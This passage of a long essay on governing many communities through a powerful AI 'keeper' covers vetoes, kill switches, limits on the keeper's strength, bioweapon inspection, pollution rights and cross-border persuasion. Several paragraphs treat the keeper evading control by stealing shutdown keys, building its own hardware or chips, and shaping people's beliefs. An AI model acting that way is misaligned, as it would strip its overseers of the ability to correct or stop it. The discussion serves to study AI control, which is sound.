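A veto gives the communities more power than information does, but it can stop the keeper from acting. In the old Polish parliament, a single deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to do so, and the country struggled to fund an army. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Arden would veto any action against itself. Even if each of the hundred communities vetoed only one in a hundred of the keeper's actions, for unrelated reasons, only about 37 percent of those actions would go ahead.

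A narrower veto would avoid most of this. For example, any twenty communities could be allowed to block a new interpretation of a rule, but not the enforcement of an existing one. The keeper could still stop Arden's tanks, and it would need broad consent before it treated a stove as an invasion. But twenty communities could also block a badly needed extension. If the southern states had held such a veto in 1964, Ollie's Barbecue could have kept turning black customers away.

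Expiry dates put the burden on those who want a power to continue. They can end a power, but legislators can also make it permanent at the first review. The American Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, contained sixteen sections that would lapse at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Congress extended the deadline and then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect telephone records in bulk, came up for renewal several times. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the section lapse in 2020.

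Somebody also has to be able to switch the keeper off. The communities could run it on hardware that shuts down every five years unless sixty of them supply a new key. That is better than a promise to retire, as long as the keeper can't steal the keys or build itself new hardware.

### A keeper that can block but not command

The communities could instead limit the keeper to blocking actions. It could stop a missile or jam a tank's engine, much as the Sysop makes a laser aimed at a house fail, but it couldn't order anyone to do anything. Its mistakes would usually be less serious than those of a keeper that can give orders, because a wrongful block takes away an option, while a wrongful order may force a community's members to do something they think is evil.

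The distinction holds only if the keeper can't attach conditions to its blocks. In 1984 Congress wanted every state to raise its drinking age to 21. It withheld part of the federal highway money from any state that refused, rather than ordering the states to comply. The Supreme Court approved this in 1987, and by 1988 every state had complied. A keeper that could block a community's trade until it changed its schools would, in effect, be commanding it to change them. So the mandate would have to let the keeper block only the forbidden act, and only while the act continues.

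A keeper that could only block actions would suit a rule against armies well, but most of UniGov's other duties would need a different institution. The keeper could stop guards from dragging a daughter back through the gate, but it couldn't fly her anywhere. It also couldn't make the community with the dirty furnaces pay its neighbours, or collect a tax to pay for its own repairs.

### How strong the keeper has to be

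All of these limits work only if someone can enforce them on the keeper. At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this problem to AI developers: "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" The communities could try to avoid the problem by building a keeper that is stronger than any one of them but weaker than nearly all of them together.

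Suppose all hundred communities are equally strong, and the keeper is as strong as K of them. If c communities try to overthrow it and the others take its side, the rebels win when c > K + (100 − c), or c > 50 + K/2. With no keeper, 51 communities can impose their will on the other 49. Overthrowing a keeper as strong as 50 communities takes 76, and overthrowing one as strong as 80 takes 91. If the keeper is as strong as 100, all the communities together can only match it.

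A keeper with a strength of 80 isn't a sovereign, because 91 communities could remove it. But the same 91 could do whatever they liked to the remaining nine. The designers therefore have to give up either a complete guarantee against coalitions or the ability to remove the keeper. It seems safer to give up the guarantee. Ninety-one communities with different values would probably find it easier to agree to remove a keeper that oppressed them all than to agree on which nine neighbours to persecute.

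Holding the keeper's strength at 80 is the harder task. An AI that could design its own chips or take over other machines might pass 100 before anyone noticed. The communities would therefore have to own the factories and power stations it depends on and be willing to shut them down early, even if that left their borders unguarded for a while.

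## Weapons and other dangers that must be stopped in advance

If Arden's tanks crossed a border while the keeper was out of action, the keeper could drive them back later, and the other communities could make Arden pay for the damage. But they couldn't count on a later remedy for an engineered virus, because it could kill people in every community within weeks, including those who were supposed to judge the case.

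### Why punishment comes too late

Punishment normally protects people by deterring offenders, and it may also make them pay for the harm. But the dead can't be compensated, and no community is rich enough to compensate the survivors of a plague that has killed hundreds of millions. Deterrence also works only on people who fear the consequences. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, so the certainty of being caught wouldn't stop them.

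The threat of punishment also does not prevent every accident. The Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, another chapter of its book on cooperation, describes how in 2015 an American military site mistakenly sent live anthrax spores instead of dead ones to laboratories in several states.

A community that disabled the keeper's power stations or corrupted its software would no longer have to fear enforcement. To prevent dangers like these, the keeper has to act on the probability of harm and search communities that have hurt nobody.

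### A thousand small chances

Suppose there are 1,000 communities of a million people each, and each community has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of causing a catastrophic release. Each community's risk is small, slightly below an American's yearly chance of dying on the road, but the combined risk is large. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 1,000 get through a year safely is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5 percent. That leaves a 9.5 percent chance of at least one release in a year, and a 63 percent chance in ten years.

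If inspection cuts each community's yearly chance of a release by nine-tenths, the chance of at least one release falls to about 1 percent in a year and 9.5 percent in ten. For n communities that each have a yearly chance p, the chance of at least one release in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

| Yearly chance for each of 1,000 communities | In one year | In ten years | In a hundred years |
|---|---|---|---|
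| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Each tenfold cut in risk gives people about ten times as long before they have run the same total risk. The number of communities matters just as much, so a hundred without inspection are about as safe as a thousand with it. If dissatisfied groups can always split off and found new communities, as many supporters of the framework hope, every new one with a laboratory adds to the danger.

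Real communities wouldn't all be equally dangerous. If ten of them each had a 1 in 100 chance and the other 990 had none, the combined chance would still be about 9.6 percent a year, and the keeper could remove most of the danger by inspecting those ten. But it would first have to identify them, and its tests would make mistakes. Suppose one community in the thousand is building a weapon, and a test detects a weapons laboratory 99 times out of 100 but wrongly accuses 1 in 100 innocent communities. If the keeper tests everyone, it will accuse about eleven communities, and ten of them will be innocent.

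### Who sets the acceptable level

People with very different values can accept the rule "no community may release a plague". It requires about as little agreement on values as the rule against armies. But it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the keeper needs a numerical limit to decide how much to inspect.

Suppose a release would kill all one billion people. If inspection has already brought each community's yearly chance of a release down to 1 in 100,000, cutting it to 1 in a million saves an average of about 9 million lives a year, which would justify almost any search. The next tenfold cut saves about 900,000 lives a year, and the one after that only about 90,000. Suppose each cut also means closing more laboratories whose medicines would have saved another 200,000 people a year. A keeper that only counted lives would make the first two cuts and refuse the third.

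Many communities would not accept that way of counting. One that cares about future generations would want the third cut as well, because a plague that kills everyone also prevents those generations from existing. Parents whose children have a disease that the closed laboratories were studying would say the keeper was sacrificing real children to avert a plague that would almost certainly never happen. A community that considers it sacrilege to let strangers into its shrine might reject any exchange rate between searches and lives. These are disagreements about first-order values, so the keeper makes a thick ruling whichever number it picks.

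But they matter much less when the danger is large. At 9.5 percent a year, the future generations, the sick children and the shrine are all likely to perish within a few decades, so nearly everyone has a reason to want the first reduction in that danger. The keeper takes sides mainly when it decides how much further to reduce it.

### Nozick on risky acts

Nozick faced this problem in his theory of the minimal state, where he asked why people shouldn't be free to violate one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation. Part of his answer is that nobody can compensate a person for being killed. He also argues that if people could break a stranger's arm as long as they paid compensation, many others would live in fear of it, and those who were never attacked would receive nothing for that fear. He concludes that a society may prohibit acts that people would fear even if they knew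 they would be compensated. Running a laboratory that might release a plague is clearly such an act.

But a society that prohibited every act that might hurt someone would have to prohibit driving. For acts that are risky but usually harmless, Nozick proposes prohibition with compensation, as he did for the protective association's riskier rivals. In his example, other people may forbid a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel, but they have to compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by helping with his taxi fares. A keeper that followed this principle could close a risky laboratory, and the other 999 communities would owe the laboratory's community compensation for the lost jobs and medicines. This seems fair, and it would discourage them from demanding closures they don't need.

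As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nozick anticipated the objection that people either have a right to forbid an act, and owe no compensation, or have no such right and shouldn't forbid it. He replied that they may have a right to forbid it only if they compensate those they stop. He also didn't want anyone to profit by threatening to do something dangerous. A community that opened a reckless laboratory just to be paid to close it would get nothing, because closing it would only return the community to where it started. But the principle of compensation depends on a theory of what counts as a disadvantage, which Nozick didn't have. If a community regards research as a sacred duty, its members may feel that replacing their salaries makes up for almost none of what they lost.

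Nozick admits that risk poses "serious problems" for a theory of natural rights. One of them is also a problem for the thousand communities. Each of many acts may be too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause fear, while all of them together are frightening. Banning them all would be too strict, since some could go ahead without harm, but somebody has to choose which ones. Nozick compares running trains with forcing passers-by to play Russian roulette using a gun with a great many chambers. The risk could be the same, yet people allow the trains because they value them. He points out that people without a state lack a central body able or entitled to make such choices. The keeper would be such a body for the communities, but it would then have to judge whose activities are valuable.

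Nozick also considers a threshold, under which an act violates someone's rights if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds a fixed value. He sees that this doesn't fit his own theory, in which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If no certain harm is too small to count, it is hard to explain why a tiny expected harm shouldn't count. But if every expected harm counts, then using a stove or riding a bicycle violates somebody's rights. To avoid that result, the keeper again has to choose a number for the threshold.

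### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's paper is about what happens if technology makes destruction much easier. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main thought experiment, a physicist in 1933 discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if a government closed every physics department or confiscated every window, the secret would still get out and people would blow up cities. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that real nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce.

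He hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. In this default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing even what nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people want destruction.

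Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, as with the easy bomb. In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to cause it, for example because whichever side strikes first will survive. In Type-2b, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as they would if the climate were far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. Type-0 is an accident that careful people don't foresee, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Inspection does little to prevent Type-0 accidents, because inspectors would also think the experiment was safe.

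Bostrom sees only limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives. Even halving the number of people who want to cause destruction might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because one person might be enough. That leaves two general remedies, preventive policing and global governance.

To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software watches for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom argues that global governance is also necessary, because a single state without such policing could let a plague escape. He compares a state that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates. If a keeper used this system,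 the Amish would have to wear the tags too.

Bostrom also thinks it may be too late to start building such a system once the danger is obvious. A scientist might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he acknowledges that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on.

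### What the critics dispute

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't say whether surveillance and global governance would be good overall. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss this, and says Bostrom calls for mass surveillance only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions.

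Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right about the trend, a keeper would be giving up privacy and research to prevent a danger that might never arrive. Civilisation's survival so far doesn't settle the question, because it would have survived this long whether civilisation-destroying technologies are impossible or people just haven't invented one yet.

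Other critics think steering technology during development makes more sense than policing its use afterwards. Bostrom partly agrees. He wants to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but he expects this to fail where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

Global governance could itself be dangerous. Bostrom worried that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it, and the Foresight Institute adds that even a well-meaning world government could give in to blackmail. Inspection that lowers the yearly risk from 9.5 to 1 percent removes 8.5 percentage points, so it is worth having only if the keeper's own chance of causing a comparable catastrophe is lower than that. A further tenfold cut, to 0.1 percent, removes only 0.9 points. If that cut requires cameras in every home, the extra power they give the keeper could easily add more danger than the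 cut removes.

### What nuclear inspectors could see

Nuclear inspections are the best human precedent for searching countries that have attacked nobody. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check. Before 1997, the agency mostly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. Inspectors visited the declared sites, counted the material, and left seals and cameras to check that nobody diverted it. The agency could request special inspections elsewhere but hardly ever did.

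This system missed Iraq's secret attempt to enrich uranium. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in order, while some of the enrichment work went on in other buildings there. The agency learned how far the programme had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. The war was about Kuwait, so it was largely luck that anyone found the programme before Iraq had a bomb.

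The next warning was North Korea, where the agency's tests in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty.

The agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A country that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel and factories that make specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work. Governments may still hide trade secrets during a visit, as long as inspectors can get their answer another way. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary. Iran stopped applying it in 2021,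 when it wanted relief from American sanctions.

The auditors had been looking for missing material, but the danger came from material they didn't know existed. A keeper that inspects only declared laboratories would make the same mistake. Governments gave the agency wider access only after two countries had deceived or defied it, but after a first failure to stop a deadly virus, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. A keeper would therefore need broad access from the start, which would increase the existing risk that its power will make it a ruler.

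Biological weapons are also much harder to inspect for than nuclear ones. The Foresight Institute observes that ordinary people have no private reason to trade in uranium or do anything resembling a nuclear test, so looking for bombs hardly intrudes on their lives. Dangerous biology happens at the scale of molecules, in small laboratories with equipment that has many innocent uses, and the Institute fears that looking for it could intrude on people's homes. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Governments later drafted an agreement to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because visits could expose companies' secrets and its own research on defences.

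AI could make these weapons easier to develop, though the best experiment so far found little effect on beginners. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists, and it used models from mid-2025, which were much less capable than later ones. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent two months later.

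### Remedies from least to most intrusive

Shared defences are the least intrusive option. Communities can filter the air in public buildings, watch for outbreaks together and prepare to make vaccines quickly. These measures work against accidents as well as attacks, and nobody has to judge a neighbour's intentions. If they stopped nine out of ten releases from becoming catastrophes, they would reduce the risk as much as the inspections in the example, without anyone entering a laboratory. Doing both would bring the combined risk down to about 0.1 percent a year, if each worked as well alongside the other. But some weapons may spread too quickly for any defence to stop.

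The Foresight Institute proposes a more forceful shared defence, in which its watchers, who also watch one another, would form part of "active shields". These are networks of sensors and machines that would detect an attack and stop it automatically. The Institute admits it greatly fears that such a shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. Rivals might also strike before anyone could deploy one, as the Institute feared they would with a dominant AI, and it has no simple answer to that risk.

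Controlling key materials affects fewer people. It works well for nuclear weapons because plutonium and enriched uranium are rare. In biology, Bostrom suggests letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody can buy a machine and do it at home. Most people would never notice, but a community that wanted to be self-sufficient would resent having to buy from outsiders who could see and refuse its orders. The controls also stop working once the ingredients are easy to get, as glass and batteries are in Bostrom's thought experiment.

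Inspection goes further because it exposes people who have done nothing suspicious, though it needn't expose everything about them. The Foresight Institute borrows the researcher Ben Garfinkel's example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which barks if a bag contains explosives and otherwise reveals nothing about its contents. Software could similarly analyse encrypted data from a laboratory and alert humans only when it found something on an agreed list. Outsiders would struggle to check that such a system kept the rest of the data private, since it is designed to hide most of what it analyses. Authorities may also prefer to see more. William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, developed a prototype that kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

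Bans on research are the most intrusive remedy, because they take away a community's freedom to do the work and usually require inspections. Bostrom thinks that ending all technological progress would be a catastrophe in itself, but he supports giving up especially dangerous lines of work. One is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs much easier to produce but nuclear power only slightly cheaper. Few communities would miss that research, but a ban on studying how viruses spread between people would be far more contentious, since the same work can help scientists prepare for the next natural pandemic. If the keeper imposed that ban, a natural virus might kill people whom the research could have saved, even though their community might never have chosen the ban.

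## Pollution, cultural influence and offence

A keeper has more time to respond to smoke than to a virus. It can wait until the harm appears, measure it and make somebody pay. But it still has to decide who should pay, and that gets harder as spillovers become less physical. A neighbour's broadcasts can change what children believe without physically harming anyone, and some people suffer just from knowing what goes on across the border.

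### Who pays for the filter

Suppose a factory earns Arden $100 million a year, and its smoke costs Brook $60 million in illness and spoiled crops. A filter that stops the smoke costs $40 million a year.

If Brook has a right to clean air, Arden fits the $40 million filter, because closing the factory would cost it far more. Arden keeps $60 million and Brook loses nothing. If Arden has a right to emit, Brook pays for the filter, because $40 million is less than the $60 million it would lose from the pollution. Arden keeps its $100 million and Brook is $40 million poorer. The factory gets a filter in both cases, and who holds the right affects only who pays for it.

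Bargaining doesn't always clean the air. If the filter cost $70 million a year and the smoke did $60 million of damage, the smoke would continue whoever held the right. If Arden had the right to pollute, Brook wouldn't buy the filter, because it would cost more than the damage. If Brook had the right to clean air, Arden would pay Brook up to $70 million a year to accept the smoke, and both would gain from any price between $60 million and $70 million.

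*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher has to pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If he doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. His incentive to keep the third steer is therefore the same in both cases.

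Economists call this result Coase's theorem, though they disagree about what it says. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, finds dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent with one another, and defends a two-part version. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start. They will also use them in the same way whoever holds the rights if, roughly, getting richer doesn't change how much people value the things at stake and everyone can afford to bid what those things are worth to them. If Arden has the right to emit and Brook has only $30 million to spend, Brook can't buy the filter and the smoke continues. If Brook had the right to clean air, Arden would fit the filter at its own expense.

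Coase wrote that people can't trade without an "initial delimitation of rights". Brook can't buy Arden's right to emit until somebody has decided that Arden has one. The keeper therefore still has to decide whether Arden has that right, even if the two communities can bargain. Efficiency doesn't help it choose when the factory gets a filter either way.

Coase rejected the reasoning that Arden makes the smoke and so should pay. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machines would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, so he thought the question was which harm was more serious. Many people find this perverse, since the smoke travels in only one direction. But if Brook built a clinic beside a factory that had stood there for fifty years, some of them would side with the factory. They would then be relying on the view that whoever was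 there first has the stronger claim, which other people may not share.

The choice also affects how communities behave before they bargain. Coase admitted that the rancher might enlarge his herd just so the farmer would pay him more to reduce it. He thought this would change how much the farmer paid but not the final size of the herd. If Arden had the right to emit, it could announce plans for a second, dirtier factory that it didn't want. Nozick's principle that nobody should profit from such threats would help, but the keeper would have to work out whether Arden had ever meant to build the factory.

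### Taxes, damages and vetoes

Coase attacked an approach he traced to the economist Arthur Pigou, in which the state taxes a harmful activity by the amount of damage it does. If the keeper taxes Arden $60 million for the smoke, Arden fits the $40 million filter to avoid the tax. But if the keeper underestimates the damage at $30 million, Arden pays the tax and keeps polluting. Even an accurate tax can be wasteful. If Brook could escape the damage by moving its orchards for $10 million, Arden would still spend $40 million on the filter unless someone arranged for Arden to pay Brook to move.

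*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) separates who holds an entitlement from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, others can take the entitlement only at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without the holder's agreement if they pay a price that a court or another public body sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, its holder may not sell it. Either community could hold the entitlement under a property rule or a liability rule, which makes four ways to deal with the smoke. The table compares them with Pigou's tax, in millions of dollars a year.

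| Rule | Arden ends up with | Brook ends up with | What the keeper must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook may forbid the smoke | 60 | 0 | Neither side's costs |
| Arden may emit if it pays for the damage | 60 | 0 | Brook's damage |
| Arden may emit unless Brook buys it off | 100 to 120 | −40 to −60 | Neither side's costs |
| Brook may stop the smoke if it pays Arden's costs | 100 | −40 | Arden's costs |
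| Arden pays a tax equal to the damage | 60 | 0 | Brook's damage |

In the third row, Brook may have to pay more than the filter costs, because it would rather pay up to $60 million than suffer the smoke, and Arden may know this.

Property rules suit a keeper that tries to make as few judgements as possible, since the communities set the price themselves. Liability rules help when too many people are involved to agree on a price, but the keeper must then value the loss. Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that lawyers had overlooked the rule in the fourth row, which could suit a poor polluter with rich neighbours. In their example, a factory burns cheap coal, employs low-paid workers and pollutes a wealthy part of town. If the homeowners can make the factory use better coal but must pay the extra cost, they get cleaner air and the workers keep their jobs. A keeper that aimed to reduce inequality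 might choose this rule, while one that held that polluters should always pay would reject it.

They also suggest that when nobody knows who could prevent the harm most cheaply, the law should place the cost on whichever side could more easily correct a mistake by striking a deal. For example, ten thousand neighbours would struggle to organise and buy out one factory. If the factory could buy them out more easily, they should have the right to clean air, because the factory can then pay for permission if its smoke is worth more than the damage. People could accept this rule without agreeing on who deserves to win, so it is fairly thin. But it is meant to minimise total cost, so it works only for harms that people are willing to measure in money.

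The keeper could also make clean air inalienable, so that Brook's leaders couldn't sell it. That would protect children who would inherit the poisoned soil but had no say in the sale. But Calabresi and Melamed warn that a ban on sales can quietly favour one group. For example, if a town can't let a chemical factory pollute its water, rich visitors may keep a beautiful resort while the townspeople lose their jobs.

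### The smelter at Trail

Smoke from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, led to an international ruling. According to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the smelter stood about seven miles from the American border, and its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in the state of Washington. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage before 1932, and the two governments left the rest of the dispute to a tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman.

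The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, so that fumes cause injury in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It took this threshold largely from US Supreme Court cases between American states. It also cited a Swiss case in which one canton objected to a shooting range just across its border. The Swiss court made the neighbouring canton improve the range, but ruled that demanding the removal of all danger went too far.

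The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage to land and timber between 1932 and 1937. Its experts spent three growing seasons studying the gas with automatic recorders, balloons and aeroplanes, and the tribunal then imposed permanent controls on the smelter. It rejected the claim that shopkeepers had lost business because the fumes had made their customers poorer, calling such losses too indirect and uncertain. It also found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock.

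This is good evidence that a court can settle a dispute about smoke without deciding how anyone should live. It also helps the opponents of a single keeper, because the governments had no authority above them and promised to obey anyway. But the case was easy in some ways, because both countries valued timber in dollars and their agreement required the tribunal to apply American law as well as international law. The hundred communities might each have their own legal tradition. They would also have to agree on what "serious" means, and counting dead trees wouldn't measure the harm from a haze that ruined the view of a holy mountain.

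One of the American cases suggests a different rule. Georgia sued two copper companies in Tennessee over fumes that were killing its forests. The Supreme Court said that a state has the final say on whether its mountains lose their trees, and that courts shouldn't lightly assume it would give up that right for money. It left Georgia to judge whether its own citizens would lose more than they gained. If every community could insist on its rights this way, the keeper would never have to put a monetary value on a forest, but any community could close its neighbours' factories.

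### When AI agents do the bargaining

Arden and Brook are only two parties, but most pollution affects far more people. Calabresi and Melamed describe a town of 100,000 people who want to turn 1,000 private plots of land into a park. The townspeople would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in all, and the owners would accept $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. An owner who guesses there is $2 million to spare has a reason to hold out for more than $8,000. If the owners demand more than $10,000 each on average, the town gets no park, even though everyone could have gained. Townspeople are also tempted to free-ride by claiming they don't care about parks.

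Krier's AI agents would make such deals easier to arrange, but an agent that serves its owner well may also bluff well. Krier expects his bargaining clubs to prevent bluffing, because all members receive the same price and exaggerating only risks losing the deal. That works if no single member can change the price. But if the sale needs everyone's consent, the price has to satisfy the most demanding owner, who can raise it by exaggerating.

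Krier offers two further remedies. One is a regular tax on the price that people claim for their property. At a rate of 1 percent, an owner who says his $8,000 plot is worth $1 million would pay $10,000 a year instead of $80. The other is to make anyone who vetoes a project reimburse the people who lose from the veto.

The second remedy changes who holds the entitlement. If Brook has to reimburse Arden's costs whenever it refuses the smoke, it no longer has a right to clean air, only a right to buy it at an official price, as in the fourth row of the table.

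Krier calls the starting right "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and he accepts that wealth affects the outcome. A poor farmer might let a rich factory pollute his land because he needs cash straight away. People also often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so rights tend to stay with whoever receives them first. To help poor people, Krier suggests public vouchers for agents, as courts provide public defenders. The vouchers would give both sides equally good negotiators, but Brook would still have only $30 million to spend on a $40 million filter.

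One commenter on Krier's essay for the Cosmos Institute worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe the people who enforce it, and that AI agents might differ in intelligence far more than humans do. Another argued that some of the effort agents would remove is useful because it shows how much people care. For example, a council learns much more from 500 people who stand in the rain to object to a factory than from 10,000 objections that software sent in a second.

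Communities may also disagree about how much harm the smoke does. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a way to regulate in spite of such disagreement. Each participant receives or pays the following amount:

(own action − average action) × price

The price depends on a result that everyone can observe later. Suppose the average community fits ten filters and Arden fits twelve. If the haze at the end of the year is bad enough to set the price at $3 million a filter, Arden receives $6 million for its two extra filters, and a community with only eight pays $6 million. A community that expects a bad year will fit more filters, so the communities don't have to agree beforehand on how bad the year will be. The payments add up to zero, and the regulator doesn't need to know what each community believes.

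This deals well with disagreement about facts, but somebody still has to decide how much a haze matters. In Andrei and Garlappi's model, everyone places the same social value on each outcome, and the regulator derives the price from that value. Two communities might measure the same haze with the same instruments, yet one might consider it trivial and the other a desecration.

Suppose the smoke only harms Brook by hiding a mountain where Brook's gods live. If Brook has the right to a clear view, it won't sell at any price, and Arden must fit the filter or close the factory. If Arden has the right to emit, Brook can offer only what it owns, which may not be enough. Who holds the right at the start can therefore determine whether the smoke stays, as well as who pays. A liability rule would require the keeper to put a price on Brook's view of the mountain. Krier's tax would be worse, because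 Brook would have to pay the most for whatever it valued most.

The keeper could avoid putting a value on a sacred mountain by giving every community the same small allowance of protected places, say 1 percent of its land. Each community would choose its own places without having to explain why. This rule would suit people with one sacred mountain better than people who consider the whole sky sacred. Protecting a badly placed mountain could also force twenty neighbours to close their factories. But communities might agree on the size of the allowance even if they would never agree on what is sacred.

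### Broadcasts, migration and persuasion

Like smoke, broadcasts cross borders and create disputes about entitlements. Arden wants a right to transmit, and Brook wants a right to keep Arden's programmes out. Both communities would agree that an orchard killed by smoke is a loss, but they may disagree about whether it is a loss when a broadcast changes someone's mind.

The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the spread of the Globo television network in Brazil, whose soap operas mostly featured women with one child or none. They found that women had fewer children in areas that received the network. A community that wants women to have careers would probably welcome this, while one that regards large families as a blessing would call it a disaster. A keeper can measure the drop in births, but it can't classify the drop as damage without siding with one community's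 values over the other's.

Governments have found it hard to agree on a rule for broadcasts. In 1982 the United Nations General Assembly voted 107 to 13 to adopt principles under which a country should get its neighbour's agreement before directing satellite television at it. The United States, Britain and Japan were among those that voted against. The opponents mainly worried about restricting the free flow of information. The two sides disagreed about whether governments or viewers should decide what people watch, not about how satellites worked.

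A keeper that followed the Trail Smelter tribunal would dismiss most complaints about cultural influence. The tribunal refused to compensate shopkeepers for business they lost because the pollution had hurt their customers, and a broadcast likewise affects a community only through the choices of the people who watch it. This rule amounts to Alexander's Strict Principle of Harm. It favours communities with rich studios and attractive ways of life, which can broadcast freely while their neighbours lose their young people. The opposite rule would let each community block whatever its leaders dislike, including programmes that many of its members want to see.

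The keeper could instead let each adult decide. Calabresi and Melamed use the term "self paternalism" for cases where people limit their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. A gambler in Brook could tell his AI agent to block Arden's casino advertisements, and to wait a week before obeying him if he changed his mind. The keeper would enforce the block without judging whether gambling is wrong. This works well for advertising to adults, but it does not help a community that considers censorship a shared duty, and someone else still has to choose for the children.

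Migration can change a community even if the newcomers never try to persuade anyone. Suppose Brook has a million voters and 600,000 of them support its ban on alcohol. If 200,001 people who oppose the ban move in and vote, they can help overturn it. They have broken no rule and have only used their right to leave another community. Brook could refuse to admit them, but if every community did the same, the exit right would be worthless. It could instead make newcomers wait ten years before voting, which would slow the change but create a class of residents who pay taxes and cannot vote. The keeper has to decide how much protection a majority deserves against becoming a minority, and traditional communities will want more protection than open ones.

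AI could make persuasion take much less effort, as with the recruiters who send each resident of a small religious town a different message. The keeper might regulate how messages reach people without judging what they say. It could require every message to name its sender and say if a machine wrote it, and it could bar communities from sending a stranger more than one message a week. An atheist pamphlet and a sermon would face the same limits. These rules would burden a religion that commands its members to preach to strangers every day more than one that seeks no converts, but the keeper wouldn't have to decide which religion is true.

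The keeper's own influence could be the hardest to limit. If it explains its rulings to a hundred million people better than any priest or politician could, they may gradually adopt its idea of what counts as harm. The communities would then agree about spillovers only because the keeper had changed their minds.

### Offence and Sen's theorem

Some spillovers harm people only through their knowledge of what happens elsewhere. People in Arden may feel sick at the thought of what happens in Brook's theatres, although they never go there. Calabresi and Melamed call such harms "moralisms" and argue that, because no objective measure of them exists, the law must either ignore them or forbid the act that causes them. Compensation would also encourage people to take offence. If Arden received a dollar for every citizen upset by Brook's theatres, its leaders would have a reason to publicise the plays.

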